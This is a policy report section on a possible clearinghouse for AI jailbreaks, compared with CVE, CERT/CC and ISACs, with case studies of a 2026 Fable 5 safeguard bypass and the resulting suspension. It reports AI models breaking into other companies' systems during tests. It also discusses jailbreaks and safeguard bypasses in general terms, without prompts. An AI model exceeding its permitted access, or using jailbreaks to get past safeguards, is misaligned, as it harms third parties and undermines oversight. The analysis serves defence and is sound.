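Software companies have warned each other about flaws for decades, mostly without sharing working attacks. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each known flaw an identifier. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, tells affected companies about a flaw before the public learns of it. In an ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center), organisations from one industry alert each other to attacks. Proposals for a jailbreak clearinghouse borrow from all three, so their merit depends partly on how well these systems work and how closely a jailbreak resembles a software flaw.

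### One Wi-Fi flaw from report to fix

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a security researcher at KU Leuven, found a flaw in WPA2, the standard that encrypted most Wi-Fi connections. An attacker within radio range could make a device reuse an encryption key and then read some of its traffic. Around 14 July, Vanhoef warned the makers of the products he had tested. Their replies convinced him that the flaw was in the standard itself, so it probably affected almost every company that made Wi-Fi equipment.

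Vanhoef couldn't easily contact all those companies alone, so he asked CERT/CC for help. On 28 August, CERT/CC sent a confidential notice to a long list of vendors. It normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists, but it can change the date. Vanhoef and CERT/CC went public on 16 October, 49 days after the notice. CERT/CC's note listed which vendors' products had the flaw, which didn't, and which vendors hadn't answered.

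The flaw, now known as KRACK, has ten CVE identifiers because the same mistake appeared in several parts of the standard. A CVE record contains an identifier, a short description, the affected products and links to further information. It doesn't include a working attack, though a link may lead to one. A shared identifier lets a router company, a hospital and the maker of a scanning tool confirm they mean the same flaw. According to the security company runZero, the non-profit MITRE operates the CVE list and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors it.

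Vanhoef held back his attack code to give people time to update. Microsoft released its fix on 10 October, Apple on 31 October and Google in November. In 2018 the security company ESET found that some Amazon Echo speakers and Kindle readers still had the flaw.

The embargo could easily have failed. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, learned of the flaw in July, and Vanhoef let them quietly release a fix in late August. Anyone who studied the change could have worked out the flaw weeks before other vendors were ready. Vanhoef later called this a bad decision and said OpenBSD would hear about future flaws closer to publication. A developer that updates a classifier on its own servers reveals much less, so an embargo on a jailbreak may be easier to keep.

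### What an ISAC adds

ISACs had little to do about KRACK beyond passing on advice, because an attacker had to be near the victim. They are more useful when criminals attack many similar organisations over the internet.

Suppose criminals use a flaw in a firewall to break into a city's network. The city's staff find the internet address the attack came from and the program the criminals left behind. They send the address and a hash of the program to their ISAC, which removes the city's name and passes both on to other members. Those members can block the address and search their own computers for the program without knowing how the attack works, even if the firewall's maker hasn't released a fix.

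Members can label a warning to show who may see it. Under the widely used Traffic Light Protocol, red limits the warning to its named recipients and clear lets anyone see it.

| Institution | What it passes on | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Identifier, description and affected products | Everyone | Usually when the vendor or researcher goes public |
| CERT/CC | Technical details, sometimes with proof-of-concept code | Affected vendors, then the public in less detail | Usually up to 45 days before publication |
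| ISAC | Traces of attacks, such as addresses and file hashes, and advice | Members | Soon after a member reports an attack |

### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

The best evidence about this system concerns how publication affects vendors. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and colleagues, 2010) used data from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to study how long vendors took to release patches. Disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor would otherwise take 100 days on average, and a patch was equally likely on any day, disclosure at the start would cut the average to 40 days.

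Vendors also responded faster to flaws CERT/CC disclosed than to flaws others disclosed. CERT/CC may be good at getting vendors' attention, but it may also have picked flaws that vendors would have treated as urgent anyway.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) gives a theoretical reason for setting a disclosure deadline. A vendor pays the full cost of writing a patch quickly but bears only part of the harm to its customers, so it usually patches later than is best for society. A coordinator can counter this by giving the vendor less time before publication. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer, which bears even less of the harm if a jailbreak helps someone attack people who have never used its model.

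*Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (2010), also by Arora and colleagues, found that vendors patched a shared flaw faster when more companies had it, even if those companies sold different kinds of product. A likely reason is that the first company to publish a fix exposes everyone else. This pressure would be weaker for jailbreaks, because a developer can retrain a classifier without announcing it. A clearinghouse could restore some of it by telling all affected developers when the first one finishes a repair.

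Publication also helps attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on decoy computers. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when a vendor patched a previously unpublished flaw, but fell when the flaw was already public. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham (2015) found that full public disclosure led to earlier attacks than more limited disclosure did, and that the attacks reached more of the potential targets, although their total volume was about the same.

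These findings support telling vendors first and setting a deadline. They are a less reliable guide to how much to publish afterwards, because they come from a time when attackers needed longer to turn a description into an attack. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2026 that hackers can now use AI to do this within minutes, and the security company Mandiant found that patches came an average of seven days after the first exploits. For jailbreaks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse to publish grades and repair times, which could keep pressure on developers without revealing the method.

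### The weaker evidence for ISACs

Much of the evidence that ISACs help is testimony from people who run or belong to them. For example, *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) describes how the security company Trinity Cyber sends several thousand indicators of attacks a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group similar to an ISAC, and uses other members' findings. Brown works for Trinity Cyber and was writing on the alliance's website. The company presumably finds membership worthwhile, but this doesn't show how many attacks the exchange prevented.

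*Helping Hands* (2022), by Xander Bouwman and colleagues, came closer to measuring the benefit of such a community. It studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that shared the addresses of malicious websites. The group mostly collected information that the security industry already had. Existing detection services had already flagged 58% of the sites when the group listed them, but only 25% of the sites related to COVID-19, the group's original concern. The COVID-19 sites made up less than 4% of the list.

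A jailbreak pool could have the same problem. Even if most of the jailbreaks members contributed were already familiar, the few new ones could be worth the effort, and counting contributions would not show how many were new.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses a mathematical model to show why members might hold back information. In the model, sharing can give companies the same level of security for less money, but each company does better still if it uses the others' information and contributes none. If too many do this, the industry can end up spending too little on security, and the benefits of sharing may disappear.

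Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, sharing information and spending on security reinforced each other, and sharing was more valuable in more competitive industries. Both papers are theoretical, so their results differ largely because they make different assumptions about how companies behave.

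An organisation can discourage free-riding by making contributions a condition of membership, as the Cyber Threat Alliance does. This works well for indicators, which a security company collects by the thousand. A quota for universal jailbreaks would be harder to set, because a company with strong safeguards might find only one in a year. A company under pressure to contribute could also meet its quota with minor jailbreaks.

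### What happened when federal money ran short

The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC) serves US state and local governments. The federal government had supported it since 2005, but in 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership with it, according to Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026). The MS-ISAC, which had been free to join, then had to charge for membership, and this unintentionally tested how much its members valued it. When the changes began, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the lowest fee was $1,495 a year, for bodies with budgets under $25 million. It later reported that membership had fallen from 18,574 to 5,618 by June 2026.

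Members left for different reasons, so the 70% drop doesn't show that they found the service useless. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure ended access for nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky left after deciding that membership wasn't an effective return on its investment. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of later break-ins at governments that stayed and governments that left. Such a comparison would be more informative, if it accounted for poorer governments being more likely to leave.

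The Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs the MS-ISAC, called the effect of federal funding cuts on its threat intelligence "minimal overall" in *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI*. It still collects data from about 400,000 devices, but it also sells memberships, so it has an incentive to play down the effect. If its assessment is right, a relatively small share of the members must have supplied most of the useful information. A jailbreak pool could likewise survive the loss of many small members but be badly damaged if one major contributor left.

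The MS-ISAC was still operating in September 2026, when its parent organisation began a pilot with OpenAI. According to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), participants will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their own systems and decide what to fix first.

CVE had a shorter but more alarming crisis in April 2025. On 15 April, MITRE confirmed that federal funding for the list would lapse the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that existing records would stay online but that it would add no new ones (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). CISA extended the contract late that night (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later said the problem had been contract administration, not a shortage of money. That would be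 only partly reassuring, since an administrative problem would still have nearly stopped a service that security teams around the world rely on.

The extension lasted eleven months. By March 2026 CISA and MITRE had negotiated a new contract, and people familiar with it said that CVE had become a protected item in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The terms are secret even from the CVE Board, which advises the programme. Its minutes (2026) record that a member asked again to see the contract and that MITRE's staff could not provide it. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own system of identifiers.

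CVE's more pressing problem now is volume. It had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September 2026 and expected about 96,000 by the end of the year, or roughly 260 a day (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). AI has made flaws much easier to find. CISA announced a plan in September to improve the records, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan didn't address how records identify the affected software. Members of Congress also want to write CISA's control of the list into law, but CISA officials have warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the programme to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

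A jailbreak clearinghouse that depended on one government contract could have the same funding problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers pay for bounties, which would reduce that dependence. But if developers also paid for the clearinghouse itself, its largest funders could be the companies whose failures it was supposed to publish.

### Attempts to include AI

In April 2025, CERT/CC published *Various GPT Services Are Vulnerable to Two Systemic Jailbreaks*, an advisory about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but was concerned about how widespread the weakness was. According to the advisory, affected companies changed their services to block the jailbreaks.

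The case shows that an existing body can take a jailbreak report to many rival developers at once. It is also a public example of jailbreaks transferring among leading models, though their safeguards were much weaker then. The advisory doesn't show how completely the changes worked. CERT/CC described both techniques to the public in general terms, which was reasonable for minor jailbreaks but could be dangerous for one that unlocked help with biological weapons.

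In President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government also promised an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across critical industries. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Officials then had a draft memo with several options but no launch date. They also wanted to avoid duplicating groups that companies already run, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The government doesn't appear to have announced a launch since.

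Cybersecurity Dive expected an AI-ISAC to help federal agencies warn businesses about threats that include vulnerabilities in AI models, so it might cover some jailbreaks. But companies and the government would have to decide whether members could exchange the prompts themselves. Working prompts would need tighter rules than the indicators an ordinary ISAC shares, which help members recognise an attack and are mostly of little use to an attacker.

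Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that opened in July 2026, handles software flaws that people find with AI, such as a mistake in a web server that a model discovers while reading the code. Despite sounding more like the body that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, it doesn't handle jailbreaks of AI models. President Trump ordered its creation in June, and the Treasury Department manages it with help from CISA and other agencies, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

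Reports reach Gold Eagle through VINCE, an online platform CERT/CC already uses to coordinate disclosure. The system checks them, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws software makers should fix first. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that it doesn't replace ordinary disclosure programmes. Companies take part voluntarily, and their legal protection for sharing cyber threat information lasts only until 11 December unless Congress renews it, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

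Critics doubt that Gold Eagle can handle the work. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts, and the outlet warned that reports could wait weeks or months for review. She also thinks the Treasury lacks the relationships it needs with researchers and vendors. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor thinks the government doesn't need to step in, because private groups already do this well. Moussouris still thinks a clearinghouse that checks reports and sends fixes to everyone affected could be valuable.

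A backlog at CERT/CC could also delay the handling of jailbreak reports. FLARE-AI, the reporting tool, sends its reports there, so analysts might have to divide their time between a jailbreak that worked on several models and thousands of software flaws. If an analyst took six weeks to read the jailbreak report, most of a 45-day embargo would have passed before any other developer heard about the jailbreak.

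Moussouris also warns that hackers could steal unpatched flaws from one central store instead of breaking into more than a thousand projects and companies. A central store of jailbreaks would save hackers less work, since only a few companies hold the best ones.

All these bodies come from computer security, and biology has no equivalent. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) writes that government and industry have no established channels for sharing information about biological misuse of AI. She wants a centre to bring the two together before the next crisis. It would have to build the trust that CERT/CC has gained over decades, while handling jailbreaks that could do far more harm if leaked than software vulnerabilities.

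### How far a jailbreak resembles a software flaw

A CVE identifier is useful because it refers to the same flaw however attackers exploit it. CVE's rules generally treat two flaws as separate if a vendor can fix one without fixing the other. That rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because a retrained classifier may block most uses of a technique and miss some. FAR.AI's testers made 1,500 jailbreaks by combining 67 techniques. A list of every combination would soon become unmanageable. A list of techniques would be shorter, but each entry would have to record how well the technique worked on different models and which other techniques it worked with.

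A CVE record can also state which version of a product fixes the flaw. The nearest equivalent for a jailbreak is a measured success rate, such as Anthropic's figure of over 99% blocked for the Amazon bypass. A list would have to record the test date, the requests used and the safeguards running, and someone would have to update the figure for each new model.

Finding out who is affected would be easier for a jailbreak than for a Wi-Fi flaw, because thousands of products use Wi-Fi but only a few companies make frontier models. A clearinghouse could try a jailbreak on all of those models in a day, but the results might soon be out of date, since a developer can change a model or its classifiers without renaming the model.

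Jailbreaks are harder to track in products that other companies build on a developer's model, because each product may add its own instructions and filters. CVE has a similar difficulty with software components. According to the CVE Board, it was preparing a pilot in early 2026 in which suppliers state whether a flaw in somebody else's component affects their own product. Companies that build on AI models could likewise state whether a jailbreak works on their products.

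The comparison is weakest for users. CVE is public largely because millions of people and organisations have to install fixes themselves, and they can't do that without knowing about the flaw. Users of a hosted model don't have to install anything, so a public list of jailbreak methods would do much less for defence than CVE does, while helping attackers at least as much. People who run open-weight models could strengthen their own filters with more detail about jailbreaks, though many would have no reason to.

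Defending against a jailbreak also depends more on having the attack itself than fixing a software bug does. A programmer who knows which line of code is wrong can often fix it from a description, and uses proof-of-concept code mainly to confirm the problem and test the repair. A developer retraining a classifier needs at least one working example of each method to start from, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. CVE's records wouldn't supply those examples, and an ISAC's indicators would be more useful for identifying attackers than for training a classifier.

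Of the three, CERT/CC's process is the best fit for sharing jailbreaks, because a researcher can give vendors the working attack privately while they prepare a fix. But everyone expects the embargoed details to become public within weeks, so CERT/CC has little reason to control what vendors do with their copies afterwards. A jailbreak prompt may still work on some developer's model years later, so a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC would need to add rules on how developers store the prompt and when they delete it.

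## Whether rival developers will share in practice

A jailbreak pool or clearinghouse would depend on what developers choose to share, just as CERT/CC can pass on only the flaws that people report to it. Developers have good reasons to withhold jailbreaks, because sharing one often reveals a weakness in their own model and helps a competitor repair its model.

### Sharing as a game

Suppose that every few months, developers A and B each find a jailbreak that also works on the other's model. A developer gains 3 points by receiving a jailbreak and loses 1 point by sending one. These numbers are invented, but the argument depends only on the gain being larger than the loss.

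| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A is one point better off if it withholds, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If they deal with each other only once, both will withhold and get nothing, although each would have gained two points if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

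Repeated exchanges can change the result. Suppose each developer shares until the other withholds, then stops for good. After every exchange, there is a probability δ that another will follow. A developer that always shares can expect 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − δ) points. A developer that withholds gets 3 points once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 2 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 3, so δ has to be at least 1/3. In general, δ has to be at least the points a developer loses by sharing divided by the points it gains when the other shares.

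This assumes that each developer notices when the other withholds, which is hard with jailbreaks, because a rival that sends nothing may have found nothing. Suppose a developer notices with probability q in each round, and a rival that withholds keeps collecting 3 points until then. For a benefit b and a cost c, sharing is worthwhile only if

q ≥ c(1 − δ) ÷ δ(b − c).

If there is a 50% chance of another exchange, each developer has to notice withholding at least half the time for sharing to last. If the chance is 90%, noticing it about 6% of the time is enough. A stable group that expects to work together for years can therefore tolerate considerable uncertainty about who is contributing. A developer that expects one company to win the AI race soon has much less reason to keep sharing.

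Permanently refusing to share with a rival that stops contributing is harsh, because the rival may have found few jailbreaks that year. A pool could instead reduce a member's access when its contributions stop and restore it when they resume. A clearinghouse that also took reports from outside researchers would sometimes discover that a member was withholding jailbreaks, because a researcher might mention sending the same jailbreak to that company months earlier.

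Repeating the exchange doesn't help when one side has little to offer. None of the combinations that broke Grok 4.5 in FAR.AI's test was universal on Claude Fable 5. If SpaceXAI's jailbreaks were worth only half a point to Anthropic, Anthropic would lose half a point in every exchange. It would need another reason to share, such as the fear that a disaster at a rival would bring strict regulation for everyone. If preventing that disaster were worth more than a point to Anthropic, it would gain by sharing even once. But a developer can also benefit from a rival's troubles, since the rival's customers may go elsewhere.

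### How a bypass took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found their bypass within days and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including models from other companies.

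A source told Reuters that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns about Anthropic's models that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, Reuters via The Straits Times, 2026). The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* puts the number of companies at six. The popular story that one phone call started the crackdown is probably too simple.

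On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company got 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat. But a senior White House official told Politico, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

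The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required government approval before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

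Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new classifier. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to proactively look for and address security risks.

### How serious the bypass was

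Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor, mainly because it found that weaker models could do the same things. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, the company added that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few simple, known vulnerabilities. It also complained that the government had described its evidence only verbally. Anthropic later reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

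The most detailed outside assessment came from Katie Moussouris, who had been shown the research privately by Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The successful requests asked for ordinary defensive help, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the answers into scripts for testing repairs. She concluded that this was not a bypass.

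Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, though she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. The administration responded, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, by casting her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her technical findings.

Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, so the letter adds little independent evidence about the bypass, though it does show how widely specialists distrusted the decision.

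Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks argued it is hard to deny that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too.

The two sides were partly judging different things. Anthropic looked at what the model had done for Amazon, while officials worried about what it could do for someone who got further past the safeguards. The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic on what the model did. Anthropic's only answer to the officials' concern was that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and it accepted that somebody would probably find one eventually.

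Moussouris also predicted that nobody could fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. The fix did make it worse for them, but the new classifier blocked the reported technique almost every time. Attackers may have lost little while Fable 5 was unavailable. Luta Security wrote in July that attackers had carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models, but it gave no figures.

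### What the suspension does to the incentives

A small chance of losing a product can end sharing. Suppose one report in fifty leads to a suspension in which the sender loses 100 points. The expected loss from sending a jailbreak rises from 1 point to 3 (1 + 0.02 × 100), which equals the value of the other developer's jailbreak. Neither developer then gains from sharing, even if they expect to deal with each other forever.

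Fable 5 does not fully fit this calculation, because Anthropic lost its product over a bypass that another company, Amazon, had found. Amazon also had something to lose, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should give other companies less opportunity to study its models. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement would probably not reassure that developer, because the agreement limits what members may do with information they receive from one another, and Amazon had found the bypass itself.

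Security specialists told Axios that developers that fear punishment may make their models less useful by removing abilities that defenders already rely on. A developer could even put less effort into finding jailbreaks in its own models.

The suspension also created some pressure to share. Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. A company that expects someone else to report a flaw in its model has a reason to report it first, with its own evidence of how severe it is. But Anthropic made these promises to a government that had just taken its best models off the market, so they are weak evidence that it will volunteer jailbreaks to competitors.

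### Missing rules for grading and reporting

The warning from Amazon to Anthropic worked as it should have. The trouble began when the finding reached the government, which had no agreed rule for which agency should assess it or how severe a jailbreak had to be before officials acted. A chance remark brought the finding to the Treasury, and the Commerce Department issued the order. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the national cyber director, the White House science office and the National Security Agency took part in the later technical talks. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

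An agreed scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about. Under the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a jailbreak rates 0 if it gives an attacker nothing that existing tools don't already provide. Officials who accepted the scale could still have disputed Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, but they would have needed evidence that Fable 5 had done something those models couldn't. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks export controls on AI may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards".

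Even a good scale might not have kept Fable 5 on the market. Albergotti reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials hadn't raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over military use of its models, although Sacks denied that the dispute played any part. Some officials may have already wanted controls, and the jailbreak gave them a reason to impose them.

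The order may not have been lawful either. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress hadn't written the underlying powers for public AI systems that people use over the internet. That would do little to reassure a developer deciding whether to share a jailbreak, since a court might take months to restore a product.

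### Four announcements of one problem

A second case from 2026, unrelated to jailbreaks, shows how developers behave when they all learn of the same problem. AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests that the testing company Irregular ran in May. Irregular told the affected developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

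OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The test systems had a live internet connection, but the models' instructions described the environment as a simulation. After Google's announcement, Irregular confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. Constantin points out that until then, the public had mostly heard of separate models escaping at separate companies, which sounded like a problem with the models' abilities. A badly configured test environment at a shared supplier needs a different fix.

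All four developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they had a confidential channel for discussing the problem. They may have used it, since a delay in telling the public doesn't prove that they kept the problem from each other. But each developer had a reason to wait before going public, because the first company to disclose bad news can expect most of the attention. A coordinator could have removed that reason by setting one publication date for everyone, as CERT/CC did for the Wi-Fi flaw in 2017.

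Irregular was the only party certain to know how many developers were affected. Outside testers will often be in that position with jailbreaks too, because they work for several companies at once. A developer's contract with a tester could allow the tester to warn other affected developers, so the tester wouldn't later have to ask the developer for permission to discuss its failure.

### What the law allows

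Antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. When competitors exchange information, the main concern is that they could use the exchange to coordinate prices or business plans. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, partly because the information is usually technical. Jailbreak prompts are also technical and contain no pricing information.

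Other things pool members might do are legally riskier. A report on an unreleased model could reveal what it can do and when it will go on sale. If members agreed to delay new models until everyone had fixed a jailbreak, they would be limiting competition, even if their aim was safety. Small developers might complain if large ones denied them information they needed to make their own products safe. Even with the Frontier Model Forum's legal safeguards, a cautious company's lawyers may prefer to share nothing when the rules are unclear.

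The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers American companies firmer protection. They can exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes without breaking antitrust law, and are protected from lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. They must first remove personal information they know isn't directly related to the threat. The Act doesn't protect price-fixing or exchanges about future competitive plans.

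The Act's definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, which could cover a jailbreak that helps people attack computer systems. But the Act defines threats in terms of harm to information systems and the data they hold. The most dangerous jailbreaks, such as those that produce instructions for a biological weapon, can harm people without harming any computer, so the Act probably doesn't protect developers who share them.

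As of early December 2026, the Act is in force, but DiMolfetta reported that it will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Congress previously let it lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November. Information that companies shared while the Act was in force would stay protected, so another lapse would mainly discourage new sharing.

Companies have lost another protection. The Department of Homeland Security closed a council where government and industry discussed threats to critical infrastructure, and replaced it with ANCHOR-CI about 15 months later. The old council protected participants from legal liability, but the new charter doesn't, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said industry leaders had relied on those protections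 to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. ANCHOR-CI deals with critical infrastructure in general, so AI developers couldn't rely on it for jailbreaks even if the government restored the protection.

SAFE, the proposed exchange for incidents involving AI agents, has no formal safe harbour (a rule that protects companies from penalties for what they report). It relies instead on the security industry's habit of sharing. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is weak evidence, because Nvidia helped write the proposal and no member had yet needed to report an embarrassing incident.

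The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting to regulators. It argues that companies would share less if taking part in an exchange could trigger a duty to report. The argument is sensible, though it also suits companies that want regulators to know less. A narrower rule could address the concern by protecting a developer from penalties for sending or receiving a jailbreak while leaving it liable if it then failed to fix its model.

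### The Paris Call

In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made a broader promise to share by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

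The promise sets no deadline, so other signatories would find it hard to tell a late alert from a withheld one, and it does little to solve the detection problem in the sharing game. Of the four developers in the Irregular case, only OpenAI and Anthropic have now promised to send such alerts. Google and Meta haven't signed, but they had already joined the Frontier Model Forum's confidential agreement, so this doesn't mean they refuse to share at all.

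## When faster defence outweighs wider misuse

Nobody has measured how much a real pool speeds up repairs or how often it leaks. A simple calculation can still show how much leak risk a given gain in speed would justify, and which unknowns matter most.

### Theories of when disclosure helps

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004), a law professor, compared the programmers' slogan "there is no security through obscurity" with the soldiers' slogan "loose lips sink ships." He argued that either can be right, depending on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

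| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

A universal jailbreak of a well-defended model belongs in Swire's "information sharing" category, because both attackers and defenders could use it. An old prompt that everyone has seen and blocked is closer to the "public domain" category. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out that Swire ranked the effects on each side only as high or low, so the table can't settle a case in which both are high.

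Swire thought disclosure helped defenders most when there were many outside users, no way to inform only the friendly ones, and no hierarchy to make them act. Only the last condition clearly applies to hosted frontier models. There are few developers, and someone who finds a jailbreak can contact them privately, but nobody can order a rival to retrain its classifier. Swire's reasoning therefore supports a closed pool more strongly than publication.

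*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, explains the limits of secrecy with the example of a pit hidden under leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but later ones learn to walk around it. Secrecy therefore protects little when attackers can easily try again, as they can with a chatbot. The defender can restore some surprise by moving the pit, which is roughly what a developer does when it retrains a classifier.

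Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity argued that Swire was wrong to treat computer and physical security alike. He asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" and contrasted this with a stolen chair, which anyone would notice. A member of a jailbreak pool might likewise never notice that somebody had copied its files.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against borrowing their rules from software security. Both supporters and critics had used software terms to discuss OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the full release of its GPT-2 language model. A software patch is often easy to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Misuse of AI more often exploits people's habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people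 from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would help attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of AI cases.

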